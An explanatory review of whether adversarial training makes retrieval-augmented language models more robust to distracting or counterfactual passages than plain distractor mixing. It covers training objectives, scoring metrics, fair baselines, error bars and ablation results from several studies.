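# Does adversarial training make retrieval-augmented language models more robust than plain distractor mixing?

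## The two ways of training, and what is being compared

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a language model and a search component called the retriever. The retriever compares the question with a large collection of text, often Wikipedia cut into passages of about 100 words, and returns the best matches. The model receives these passages along with the question and writes an answer. RAG gives the model access to facts that its training data lacked or that have changed since, and developers can update the collection without retraining the model. But the answer then depends on the retrieved passages, which often don't contain the information needed and may be wrong.

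Developers can reduce this weakness by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Plain distractor mixing adds useless passages to the training inputs so that the model practises answering with them present. In adversarial training, the developer finds the passages that hurt the current model most, or trains a second model to write false ones, and trains on those. Several papers report that adversarial training produces more robust models. It also takes more computing and engineering, so a developer has reason to ask how much robustness it adds.

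### How a passage can spoil an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, give the usual formula for the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*, which with *C* for the set of retrieved passages reads

$$G(a \mid q, C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, C; \theta)$$

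Here $a_t$ is the *t*-th token of the answer, $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, *T* is the length of the answer, and θ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The passages *C* appear in every factor, and the formula has no term that separates useful passages from junk, so any passage can shift the probability of any token.

An irrelevant passage can make a model lose an answer it already had. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly from the question alone, but wrongly when given a retrieved passage about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who played a character named Cooper Barrett. The researchers then examined cases like this by hand, forty for each setting.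 On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result for the question, but in only 37% when it belonged to a different question. Copying therefore explains many of the errors, but an unrelated passage can also lead the model to a wrong answer that the passage doesn't contain.

In those cases the model had been relying on memory. Accuracy also suffers when the input includes a passage with the right answer. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, found that one on-topic passage without the answer sharply cut accuracy, and Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the result. Their Llama-2-7B scored 56.5% with the right passage alone. Adding one on-topic passage without the answer reduced this to 45.9% when the added passage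 stood between the right passage and the question. When the right passage stood next to the question, the score fell to 42.8%, a drop of about 14 percentage points, or 24% of the original score.

Newer models are more robust, but distractors still hurt them. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that adding one highly distracting passage to the right one lowered their scores by roughly 6 to 11 points, with the largest model losing about 6. Unrelated passages do much less harm, even when there are many of them. When Mazuryk and colleagues added fourteen random Wikipedia passages, Llama-3-8B fell from 87.0% to 85.1% and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed, provided that the prompt and the length limit left the models room to answer.

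### Four kinds of passage

One question from Amiraz and colleagues can illustrate the kinds: which movie has the song "On the Road Again"? The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*.

- A **gold passage** contains the correct answer. Here it is an encyclopedia entry on the song, which records that the film's executive producer approached Willie Nelson about writing it.
- A **retrieved distractor** is a passage that the retriever returned for this question and that lacks the answer. A passage about Nelson's other songs in films would qualify. It shares the singer and most of the vocabulary with the question.
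- An **irrelevant distractor** also lacks the answer, but it comes from another question's results or from the collection at large. The passage about Jason Gerhardt would do.
- A **counterfactual passage** is on topic and contains a false answer. An example is the entry on the song with *Smokey and the Bandit II* in the place where *Honeysuckle Rose* stood.

In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make their counterfactual passages this way, replacing the answer in a gold passage with a wrong one. The category has no sharp boundary, however. Amiraz and colleagues had a strong language model write a passage that calls the link between the song and *Smokey and the Bandit II* a popular misconception. Although this passage denies the false answer, Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, still answered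 *Smokey and the Bandit II* after reading it straight after the gold passage. With a passage about Nelson's other film songs in its place, the model answered correctly.

Names for these kinds vary between papers, and "random" is the most confusing one. Yoran and colleagues use it for the top search result for a different question, which is an irrelevant distractor. Ding and colleagues use "Random Document" for a random pick from the same question's search results, which may be a retrieved distractor or the gold passage. They call a passage from another question's results an "Irrelevant Document". Mazuryk and colleagues, following *The Power of Noise*, draw random passages uniformly from a collection of 21 million. A finding that "training on random documents works well" therefore means different things in different papers.

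Second-hand descriptions also cause confusion. Amiraz and colleagues say that Yoran's group draws uniformly from the top search results, but Yoran and colleagues describe an equal chance of using the top result, a low-ranked result or a result for another question. Papers also use the word "relevant" differently. Fang and colleagues use "relevant retrieval noise" to mean a retrieved distractor, while the "relevant documents" of Mazuryk and colleagues contain the answer.

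### Plain distractor mixing

The simple way of training starts from a list of questions with known answers. For each question the developer runs the retriever, picks one or more passages by a fixed rule, joins them to the question to form the input, and sets the true answer as the target. Fine-tuning then uses the ordinary loss for language models:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

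In this formula *x* is the whole input, including the passages, *y* is the true answer and |*y*| is its length in tokens. The loss is small when the model gives the true answer a high probability, and each training step changes θ slightly to reduce the loss. The ordinary loss contains no label for which passage is bad, so the model can learn about bad passages only from the fact that the same kind of answer is correct whether the passages help or not.

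Yoran and colleagues apply the rule described above, with the top result, a low-ranked result and another question's result each used a third of the time. For simple factual questions, they needed 1,000 training questions and at most a few hours of training. Each input for these questions holds the evidence from one search, so when that evidence is a distractor, the model can only answer from memory.

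*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) puts more passages in each input. A share *P* of its training examples contains the gold passage among distractors, usually four, and the rest contain only distractors. Standard supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer with its reasoning written out and quotations from the gold passage. The two recipes train separate skills, answering from memory and finding the right passage among five. Both count as plain distractor mixing because the rule for drawing passages stays the same throughout training, whatever the model gets wrong.

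### Adversarial augmentation

Adversarial augmentation keeps the question, the true answer and the loss, and changes the rule. The developer now picks the passage that gives the current model the highest loss. The idea comes from image classification, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective that later work has adopted. It combines a worst-case loss *W* for each single example with a search for parameters that keep *W* low on average:

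$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, W(\theta, x, y)$$

As before, *x* is an input, *y* its correct output and *L* the loss of a model with parameters θ. δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes that an adversary may make. For images, 𝒮 might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a tiny amount. The inner maximum, *W*, represents the attack and is the loss under the most damaging change in 𝒮. The symbol 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over examples (*x*, *y*) from the data distribution 𝒟. The outer minimum represents the defence, the search for parameters that make the average as small as possible. A model that reaches a very low value resists every change in 𝒮, but it may not resist changes outside 𝒮.

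Passages do not vary by tiny amounts, so for RAG the set 𝒮 becomes a list of ways to build the input. Fang and colleagues write

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{da\in DA} L(\theta, da(x), y)\Big]$$

where *x* is now the bare question and *da*(*x*) is the question with passages added. The set *DA* has four members: the gold passage alone, and the gold passage together with a retrieved distractor, an irrelevant distractor or a counterfactual passage. In the image case the inner maximum requires a search. Here the program computes four losses and takes the largest. (Their full method, RAAT, adds a penalty on the gap between the largest and the smallest loss, and a second task.)

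In the same notation, plain mixing replaces the maximum with an average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{da\sim\pi}\left[L(\theta, da(x), y)\right]$$

with π a fixed set of probabilities over *DA*. Suppose that for some question the four losses are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. Mixing with equal probabilities reduces their mean, 0.475. Adversarial augmentation works on the 0.9 alone and returns to the others only once one of them has become the largest.

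One reason to train on the maximum loss is that a low average can hide a kind of passage that the model still handles badly. Another is that training on inputs the model already handles well teaches it little. However, mixing over the same *DA* also includes the hard inputs, at a lower weight, and the ordinary loss already gives larger corrections where the model does badly. If the four losses are close together, as they may be in a strong model, the maximum and the average are nearly equal. The formulas alone don't show which of these considerations matters more.

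The set of permitted passages can also be open-ended. In *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a second language model writes the bad passages and is rewarded during training for those that make the true answer less probable.

Work on other text tasks offers a mixed precedent for this comparison. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) trained classifiers to withstand synonym replacement. They distinguished offline augmentation, which generates damaging examples once against a finished model and then trains a new model on them, from online augmentation, which generates new examples at every step against the current model. Adding four to eight random variants of each training example matched or beat offline augmentation and trained about ten times faster. Online augmentation did clearly better than offline but needed a lot of computation.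 Replacing words with synonyms is very different from adding retrieved passages, but the result is a reason to take the random baseline seriously.

Fang and colleagues borrow these terms, calling noisy training offline and their own method online. Their method is partly both, because all four inputs for each question exist before training starts and only the choice among them depends on the current model.

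### Counterfactual augmentation

Training on counterfactual passages is a change in the data, though it is often called adversarial training. A developer can add these passages to plain mixing at a fixed rate, or use a min-max objective to select them when they raise the loss most. Any gain from including them in the training set at all is separate from a gain due to the min-max objective.

The target answer matters as much as the passage. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, mixed counterfactual passages into training without an adversary and set the false answer as the target. One example asks which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, with a passage that has The Rolling Stones in place of Pink Floyd. Their method trains the model to reply "The Rolling Stones", because they wanted users to be able to update a model's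 knowledge through its input. For irrelevant passages, the target is whatever the original model answers from memory.

Fang and colleagues keep the true answer as the target, which trains the opposite habit. Their inputs also include a gold passage containing that answer, but the two passages contradict each other, so the model needs another cue to choose between them. That cue could be its memory of the fact or a trace that the swap left in the wording.

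### Scoring the answers

All these studies score answers by comparing the model's output with a reference answer. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Subspan EM gives 1 if the output contains the reference anywhere. F1 measures word overlap as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where precision *p* is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference and recall *r* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output.

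Suppose a model answers the question about the song with "It was Honeysuckle Rose". EM is 0 because of the two extra words, while subspan EM is 1. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2, so F1 is 0.67.

Subspan EM is too lenient, since "*Smokey and the Bandit II*, not *Honeysuckle Rose*" would also score 1. It can be too strict as well. Mazuryk and colleagues point out that "Roosevelt" fails when the reference is "President Roosevelt". However, Amiraz and colleagues accept "George Washington" when the reference is "Washington". Both papers use a measure of this type and call it "accuracy".

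The choice of metric can change the measured gain from training several-fold. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, Zhu and colleagues scored the same outputs of an untuned Llama-2-7B at 38.3 by subspan EM, 22.3 by F1 and 8.5 by EM. The untuned model tends to add extra words to its answers, which lowers its F1 and EM scores. A model fine-tuned with RAAT scored 46.8 by subspan EM and 45.1 by EM on the same test, so its lead over the untuned model is about 37 points by EM and 8.5 by subspan EM. Much of that difference comes from answering briefly. Any fine-tuning on short reference answers, including plain distractor mixing, teaches a model to do this, so the gap to an untuned model is a poor measure of the adversary's value. The more useful comparison is between a model fine-tuned with adversarial augmentation and one fine-tuned with plain distractor mixing.

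## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A paper on adversarial training usually compares its method with the untuned model, a model fine-tuned only on gold passages, and one or more models fine-tuned with plain distractor mixing. The improvement over each baseline measures something different, and most of these improvements are partly due to factors other than the adversary.

### The parts of a reported gain

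Suppose a developer starts from an untuned model and trains a series of versions, each adding one ingredient to the previous one. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Ingredient added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, on gold passages only | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| One type of noise | 55 | 62 | 7 |
| More types of noise | 62 | 67 | 5 |
| Adversarial selection or loss | 67 | 69 | 2 |

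The final model leads the untuned model by 39 points, the gold-trained model by 14, the model trained on one type of noise by 7, and the model trained on the same types of noise as the final model by 2. A paper could accurately report any of these gains, but ordinary fine-tuning with more varied data accounts for 37 of the 39 points, and the adversary adds 2.

The last row needs a plain mixing baseline that matches the adversarial method in noise types, number of examples and tuning effort. If the baseline falls short on any of these, the last row includes points that belong in the upper rows. The points in the upper rows also depend on the order of the steps. Fine-tuning on gold passages comes first here, so its row includes gains that any fine-tuning would bring, such as from learning to answer briefly. The order doesn't affect the last row, because its two models differ only in the adversary.

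### Noise types and ungrounded inputs

If the adversarial method trains on counterfactual passages and the baseline does not, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of more varied training passages. Fang and colleagues compare RAAT with four fine-tuned baselines, three of which have this problem. One trains only on gold passages, one on the top two search results, and one follows the method of Yoran's group, which includes no counterfactual passages. RAAT trains on all three types of bad passage, and the test contains all three. The fourth baseline, RALM-multiple, also trains on every type but with the ordinary loss, so only the comparison with it comes close to isolating the adversary's effect.

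A fair comparison must also hold fixed the share of ungrounded inputs, those without a gold passage. A model that always sees a gold passage in training does not need to learn to answer from memory. In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0%, 20% and 50% ungrounded inputs. Accuracy on ungrounded test inputs rose steadily with that share, although the training used no adversary. A method that trains on half ungrounded inputs could therefore beat a baseline that trains on none because of that difference alone.

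### Examples and updates

Adding noise types often means adding training. RALM-multiple uses each of the 4,500 training questions in four inputs, for 18,000 in total, while the baseline built on the recipe of Yoran's group has one input per question. With the same batch size and number of passes through the data, RALM-multiple takes four times as many update steps, so its lead over that baseline combines the effects of more varied noise and longer training. RAAT computes four losses per question but updates the model once, for 9,000 updates over two passes. A reader needs the number of questions, inputs and updates to judge whether two methods had equal training.

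Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested how much of the gain from data augmentation comes from more training. They fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller and older language model, to classify short texts from about 10 or 20 labelled examples. They compared methods that reword the examples with a baseline called Copy, which only duplicates them. Starting from 20 examples, the average score over five datasets was 56.6 without augmentation, 57.6 with Copy, and between 56.0 and 57.8 with each of six established rewording methods. Adding real examples raised it to 70.7.

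Classifying short texts is very different from answering questions with retrieved passages, but the same control is easy to apply. A copy baseline for RAG would show the model each question four times with the same passages. The study also found that new examples written by a large language model did help, with the best method reaching 61.5. So if an adversary writes new passages, the baseline should also train on generated passages, chosen without regard to how much they hurt the model's answers.

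### Tuning effort

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can change a fine-tuned model's score by more than the method under study does. When Piedboeuf and Langlais tuned the learning rate and trained for longer, BERT's score without augmentation rose from an earlier paper's 52.9 to 60.6 on film reviews, and from 48.6 to 66.8 on voice commands. These improvements were larger than the gains the earlier papers had reported for augmentation, which had looked useful because the baseline was undertrained.

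Adversarial methods also have more settings to adjust. RAAT's loss has three weights that plain mixing lacks, and each one gives the developer another chance to fit the validation data. Searching equally hard for each method's best settings is a stronger control than giving every method the same settings, because one learning rate may suit one method better than another. Ding and colleagues report a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for training, whereas Shen and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates for every fine-tuning run.

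Research on image classifiers has faced the same problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared plain training with eight methods for making classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as drawings after training on photographs. They gave every method 20 random trials of its settings. One of the eight, group DRO, gives more weight to the groups of training images with the largest errors, so it closely resembles training on the noise type with the largest loss. Its accuracy averaged 65.5% over seven datasets, against 67.0% for plain training. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a strong baseline removes much of these methods' reported advantage, not that the methods can never help.

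Their study also shows that the choice of validation data affects results. Choosing the settings on images of the same kind as the test images raised the average for plain training from 67.0% to 68.9%. In a RAG study, tuning the adversarial method on the test set's type of noise and the baseline on something else gives the adversarial method a similar advantage.

### Separate scores for each kind of input

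Shen and colleagues define a robust model as one that returns the correct answer when the retrieved text contains it, and otherwise gives the same answer it would have given without retrieval. Testing this requires separate scores for inputs with only the gold passage, inputs that mix the gold passage with bad ones, and ungrounded inputs, where no passage contains the answer. A score with no passages is also useful because it shows how well the model could do on ungrounded inputs by ignoring the passages.

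An overall average can hide a tradeoff between performance on noisy inputs and performance on gold-only inputs. If a method gains four points on noisy inputs and loses four on gold-only inputs, its average over equal numbers of both stays the same, but a user with an excellent retriever is worse off. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the retriever fails.

Fang and colleagues report results separately for gold-only inputs and each type of noise, but every input contains a gold passage. They kept only questions for which the search returned at least two gold passages among ten, which left 1,833 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, and then sampled from those. Their test therefore doesn't measure how well a model answers from memory when retrieval fails. Ding and colleagues give the model the top five search results, whatever these contain, and report one score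 per dataset. This is closer to ordinary use, but a reader can't tell whether a gain came from inputs with a gold passage or without one.

### The same base model, and a score that ignores format

The gain from fine-tuning at all, the first row of the invented table, varies widely between base models. In Ding and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with one randomly chosen search result per question raised the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 2.2 to 41.1 EM, averaged over four datasets, a gain of 39 points. The same training raised the newer Llama-3-8B by 13.5 points, from 34.8 to 48.3. Much of this difference probably comes from the effect of answer length already described. On WebQuestions, the untuned Llama-2 model scored 0 by EM but 13 by F1.

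Comparing models of different sizes also fails to isolate the effect of adversarial training. Fang and colleagues' 7B model, fine-tuned only on gold passages, beat an untuned Llama-2 70B by about 17 points on exact match but less than 9 on F1. Both models in a comparison must start from the same base model.

Shen and colleagues scored their models by recall, which ignores extra words in the output. They read 100 cases from each dataset and found that recall agreed best with human judgement. Recall is too lenient in the same way as subspan EM, so it helps to report a strict score such as EM beside it. If a model leads on EM but not on recall, the difference is probably due to output format.

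### How large a gap could be chance

Two equally good models rarely score the same on a finite test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy over the whole pool, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

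where *p* is the accuracy as a fraction and *n* the number of questions. Ding and colleagues' WebQuestions test has 278 questions, so at an accuracy of 50% the standard error is 3.0 points. Fang and colleagues' test has 3,000 questions, and at 80% the standard error is 0.7. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 6 points for the small test and 1.4 for the large one.

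Both scores in a comparison have error, so if the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 1.4 times that of one score. A lead would then have to exceed about 8 points on the 278 questions, or 2 points on the 3,000, to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Both models normally answer the same questions, however, and a paired test uses this. It takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute a difference of zero. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the adversarially trained model gets right and *c* the share that only the baseline gets right. The lead is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

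$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the accuracies are 81% and 79% on 3,000 questions, with *b* = 0.06 and *c* = 0.04. The paired standard error is 0.58 points, so the 2-point lead is about 3.5 standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. The unpaired standard error is 1.03 points, which makes the same lead about 1.94 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

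A paired test requires each model's answer to every question, but published tables give only averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. Using the latter as a rough substitute, a lead must be about 6 points on the 278 questions, or 1.4 on the 3,000, to be statistically significant. This may be too cautious for models that share a base model and most of their training data, since they tend to agree on more questions.

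Miller also gives the number of questions needed to detect a lead of size δ:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here ω² is the variance of the per-question differences. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. With ω² = 1/9, close to the value in the example above, detecting a 3-point lead takes 969 questions. Detecting a 1-point lead takes nine times as many, about 8,700.

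These formulas assume that each question counts once. Fang and colleagues tested each model on the same 3,000 questions under four conditions, but the average over all four is not based on 12,000 independent answers, because a question that is hard in one condition is likely to be hard in the others. Treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.37 points at 80% accuracy. The true figure is between 0.37 and 0.73, and can be calculated by grouping the answers by question. Miller found that grouping by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions share a passage.

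The model's output can add noise too. Ding and colleagues left each model's default sampling settings in place, so the same model could answer the same question differently on a second run. Wang found that this run-to-run variation usually exceeded the paired variation between questions, so averaging several answers per question can make a comparison considerably more precise. Shen and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most probable candidate answers at each step and involves no random sampling.

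### Several training runs

A paired test compares two trained models, but the claim is about two training methods. Retraining with the same method and a different random seed changes the order of the examples and the choice of distractors, so the resulting model scores differently. A small test error on each model does not measure this variation.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much results vary between training runs on five tasks, including text classification with BERT. They changed one source of randomness at a time and retrained 200 times for each. The choice of data caused the most variance. The starting parameters and the order of the examples each caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting parameters. Together, these effects were about as large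 as the typical improvement a new paper reports over the previous one. The models were small, and fine-tuning a large language model may be more stable, but even modest variation could account for a gap of one or two points.

Because scores vary between training runs, a fair comparison requires training each method several times and comparing the averages and their spread. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, and Piedboeuf and Langlais averaged 15 runs. The main result tables of Fang and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues give one score per method without an error bar. Readers can use the size of the test to estimate the error due to the choice of questions, but they can't estimate the variation between training runs from a single score.

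## How far plain distractor mixing gets on its own

Several studies change one part of plain distractor mixing at a time and retrain the model, which indicates how strong a plain baseline can be. Most date from 2023 and 2024 and use Llama-2 or models of similar age. Their scores are out of date, but developers still have to make the same choices.

### Training on one kind of passage

Fine-tuning on gold passages alone can make a model less robust. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama-2 and three Vicuna chat models, ranging from 7 to 33 billion parameters, this way. They tested the models on AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions with the ambiguities removed. When the input held a retrieved distractor and no gold passage, average recall fell from 36% before fine-tuning to 15% after, because the models had learned to rely on the passage they were given.

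In *Context Matters*, Schumacher, Haji and colleagues (2024) found a larger drop on questions about dated events in news archives. They had GPT-3.5 write a relevant passage for each question and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on those passages alone. The model's answers contained the correct answer 80.7% of the time with a relevant passage, 21.6% with no passage and 1.3% with an irrelevant one.

They also tried the opposite, training on irrelevant passages alone. The same model then scored 19.5% with a relevant passage, down from 64.4% before fine-tuning. This was slightly below its score with no passage, so it had learned to ignore passages. Mistral-7B's score collapsed in the same way, while Gemma-7B's fell only from 76.6% to 55.2%.

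Training on a mix of relevant passages, relevant passages with false dates, irrelevant passages and questions without passages avoided both failures. Llama-3-8B trained on this mix scored 79.7% when given relevant passages, one point lower than after training on relevant passages alone. It scored 23.0% when given irrelevant passages, almost 22 points higher.

The result was less clear on a second dataset with only about 350 training questions and 75 test questions. Gemma-7B averaged 57.3% over the four kinds of input whether it trained on the mixture or on irrelevant passages alone. With 75 test questions, the standard error of one score is around 5 points, so this test could easily miss a real difference.

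A method can therefore beat a gold-trained model by a wide margin just by including distractors. In *RAGShaper* (2026), which trains an agent to search for answers, average EM fell from 48.8 to 33.8 when the developers removed distractors from training. The 15-point drop measures the value of training with distractors at all, though this was not plain mixing because a program generated them.

### The share of inputs without the answer

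Shen and colleagues varied the share of ungrounded inputs, which held only distractors, while keeping the number of training examples at about 3,000. The other inputs held only gold passages, so more distractors meant fewer gold passages. The table gives the average recall of the five models, in per cent, after fine-tuning all their parameters. The "no passage" column is for models that trained and answered without passages. A fully robust model should match their recall on ungrounded inputs.

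| Dataset | No passage | Gold passage, 0 / 20 / 50% ungrounded training | Distractor, 0 / 20 / 50% ungrounded training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (general knowledge) | 46 | 76 / 76 / 75 | 15 / 38 / 42 |
| ePQA (Amazon products) | 53 | 80 / 79 / 79 | 42 / 50 / 53 |
| SciQ (science) | 59 | 81 / 82 / 81 | 30 / 53 / 55 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 19 | 48 / 53 / 51 | 6 / 11 / 12 |
| TopiOCQA (conversation) | 45 | 69 / 68 / 68 | 23 / 36 / 38 |

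Recall with the gold passage barely changed on four of the datasets, even when half the training inputs lacked the answer. Most of the gain in recall with a distractor came by the time 20% of the inputs, about 600 examples, lacked the answer. At half, recall with a distractor was within a point of recall without a passage on ePQA and within about 4 points on AmbigQA and SciQ. The ePQA result is weaker evidence because most of its questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing scores well.

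MuSiQue and TopiOCQA are the exceptions. MuSiQue questions require the model to combine facts from at least two passages, and TopiOCQA questions depend on earlier turns of a conversation. The models stayed 6 to 7 points below the no-passage level on both, and on MuSiQue that gap is a third of the whole score. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer inputs may need more training data.

The MuSiQue average also hides losses when the gold passage is provided. Llama-2-7B rose from 32.7% to 51.4% as the ungrounded share went from zero to half, largely because training on gold passages alone had damaged it, while Vicuna-13B fell from 53.8% to 48.9% and Vicuna-33B from 55.7% to 51.4%. The two Vicuna models also lost 6.6 and 4.5 points under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. With 200 test questions, any one of these drops could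 be chance. Four drops together suggest a real loss on hard questions, although they all come from the same test questions.

In the RAFT design, the gold passage sits among distractors, and Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training examples that kept it. The best share was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, even though the test input always held the gold passage and four distractors. They recommend 80%, which was not the best value on any of the three datasets. They explain the lower values by arguing that a model trained without the gold passage has to memorise answers. Memorising is useful in RAFT because the test questions concern the same document collection as the training questions, but it may be less useful for a model that must handle new collections.

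No single share suits every dataset, so a fair comparison has to tune it for the plain baseline too. The choice of training questions also matters. If the model doesn't know an answer and the passages lack it, training on that answer teaches the model to guess. To reduce this risk, Yoran and colleagues dropped the simple factual questions that a version of GPT-3, a much larger model, couldn't answer from memory. Their smaller model may still not have known all the remaining answers.

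### Which distractors to mix in

Yoran and colleagues tested whether the kind of distractor matters by training three versions of Llama-2-13B. They trained one without passages, one always with the top search result, and one with their equal mixture of top results, low-ranked results and results for other questions. They trained each version with three random seeds and tested it on 500 questions from each of three datasets, two of them multi-hop. The table shows the average lead, in points, of the version trained on the mixture.

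| Passage at test time | Lead over training without passages | Lead over training on top results |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Result for another question | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Compared with training on top results, the mixture helped almost only when the test passage was irrelevant. A likely reason is that training on top results already mixes in distractors. The researchers didn't require the top result to contain the answer, so the training data included a distractor whenever the search engine ranked one first. It included far fewer passages on other subjects.

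On Natural Questions, when the test passage was the top result, the model trained on the mixture scored 45.7 EM and the model trained on top results scored 46.3, a gap of about one standard deviation between seeds. With irrelevant passages, the mixture-trained model scored 33.8, close to the 34.1 of a model that trained and answered without passages, while the model trained on top results scored 31.4. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets, where the mixture-trained model scored within 0.6 points of the no-passage model.

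This robustness carried over less reliably to new kinds of questions. The researchers trained on the two multi-hop datasets together and tested on Bamboogle, a set of 120 harder multi-hop questions. With irrelevant passages, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6, against 38.4 for the one trained on top results. But the untuned model had scored 47.4 from memory, so fine-tuning had lowered performance and mixing did not fully restore it.

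Distractors also differ by retriever. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, give the example of a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria. The top five distractors from e5, which compares learned numerical representations of texts, all describe Nigeria or a part of it. Those from BM25, which matches words, include passages on wind direction in general and the climate of the United Kingdom. When the researchers placed distractors from each retriever beside a gold passage, the e5 distractors hurt untuned models more.

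They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Natural Questions with passages from BM25, e5 or both, and tested each version with those two retrievers and two others. The version trained on both did best with all four. The version trained on BM25 passages transferred better to Contriever, whose search quality is close to BM25's, and the version trained on e5 passages transferred better to BGE, which performs more like e5. Plain mixing with a single retriever can therefore fit the model to that retriever's mistakes, and adding a second retriever is a simple remedy that needs no adversary.

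### How many passages

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of distractors beside the gold passage in training and tested on the top three search results. Three distractors worked best on Natural Questions, two on TriviaQA, and one on the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA. Training on the gold passage alone was often worse. The main RAFT experiments use four distractors throughout, more than the best number on any of these datasets, so they may understate what the method can do.

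Jin and colleagues used longer inputs, training Gemma-2-9B on 10, 20 or 40 retrieved passages per question, or on a number that varied by question. On Natural Questions, training on 40, about as many as fit in the model's input, gave the best accuracy at every number of test passages from 10 to 40. The two studies are hard to compare because RAFT adds distractors to a known gold passage, while a longer list of search results brings in more gold passages as well as more distractors. A comparison should also tune the number of passages on both sides.

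### Data, learning rate and the form of the answer

A plain baseline may also be weak because it was trained on too little data. Jin and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on 5,000 to 200,000 examples from four datasets and measured accuracy on Natural Questions, averaged over inputs of 10 to 40 passages. Accuracy was 58.1% with both 5,000 and 20,000 examples, 60.2% with 50,000 and 61.8% with 200,000. Yoran's group needed only 1,000 questions to bring a model's accuracy with irrelevant passages close to its accuracy with no passages. A small training set may be enough to stop irrelevant passages from lowering accuracy, while skill at reading long lists of search results keeps improving with more data. The gain of nearly 4 points from more data is large enough to reverse a comparison between methods trained on different numbers of examples.

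In their main experiment, Jin and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 examples with 40 passages each and tested them on nine datasets not used in training. The models beat the developers' chat versions given the same passages. In most cases they also beat models fine-tuned and tested on questions without passages. The experiment did not include a model trained only on gold passages, so part of the gain may come from learning to read passages, with or without distractors.

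Shen and colleagues tried about a dozen learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻³. For the 7B and 13B models, the best rates were around 10⁻⁶ when they trained all the parameters and around 10⁻⁴ with LoRA. Using one rate for both methods would have made one look much worse than it is. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they may have picked the rates that did best on the test questions, which would raise all the scores a little. The other studies were less thorough, and their results may understate what plain mixing can do. Yoran's group took its training settings from a public example, and Schumacher's group used one rate for all its models after some manual trials.

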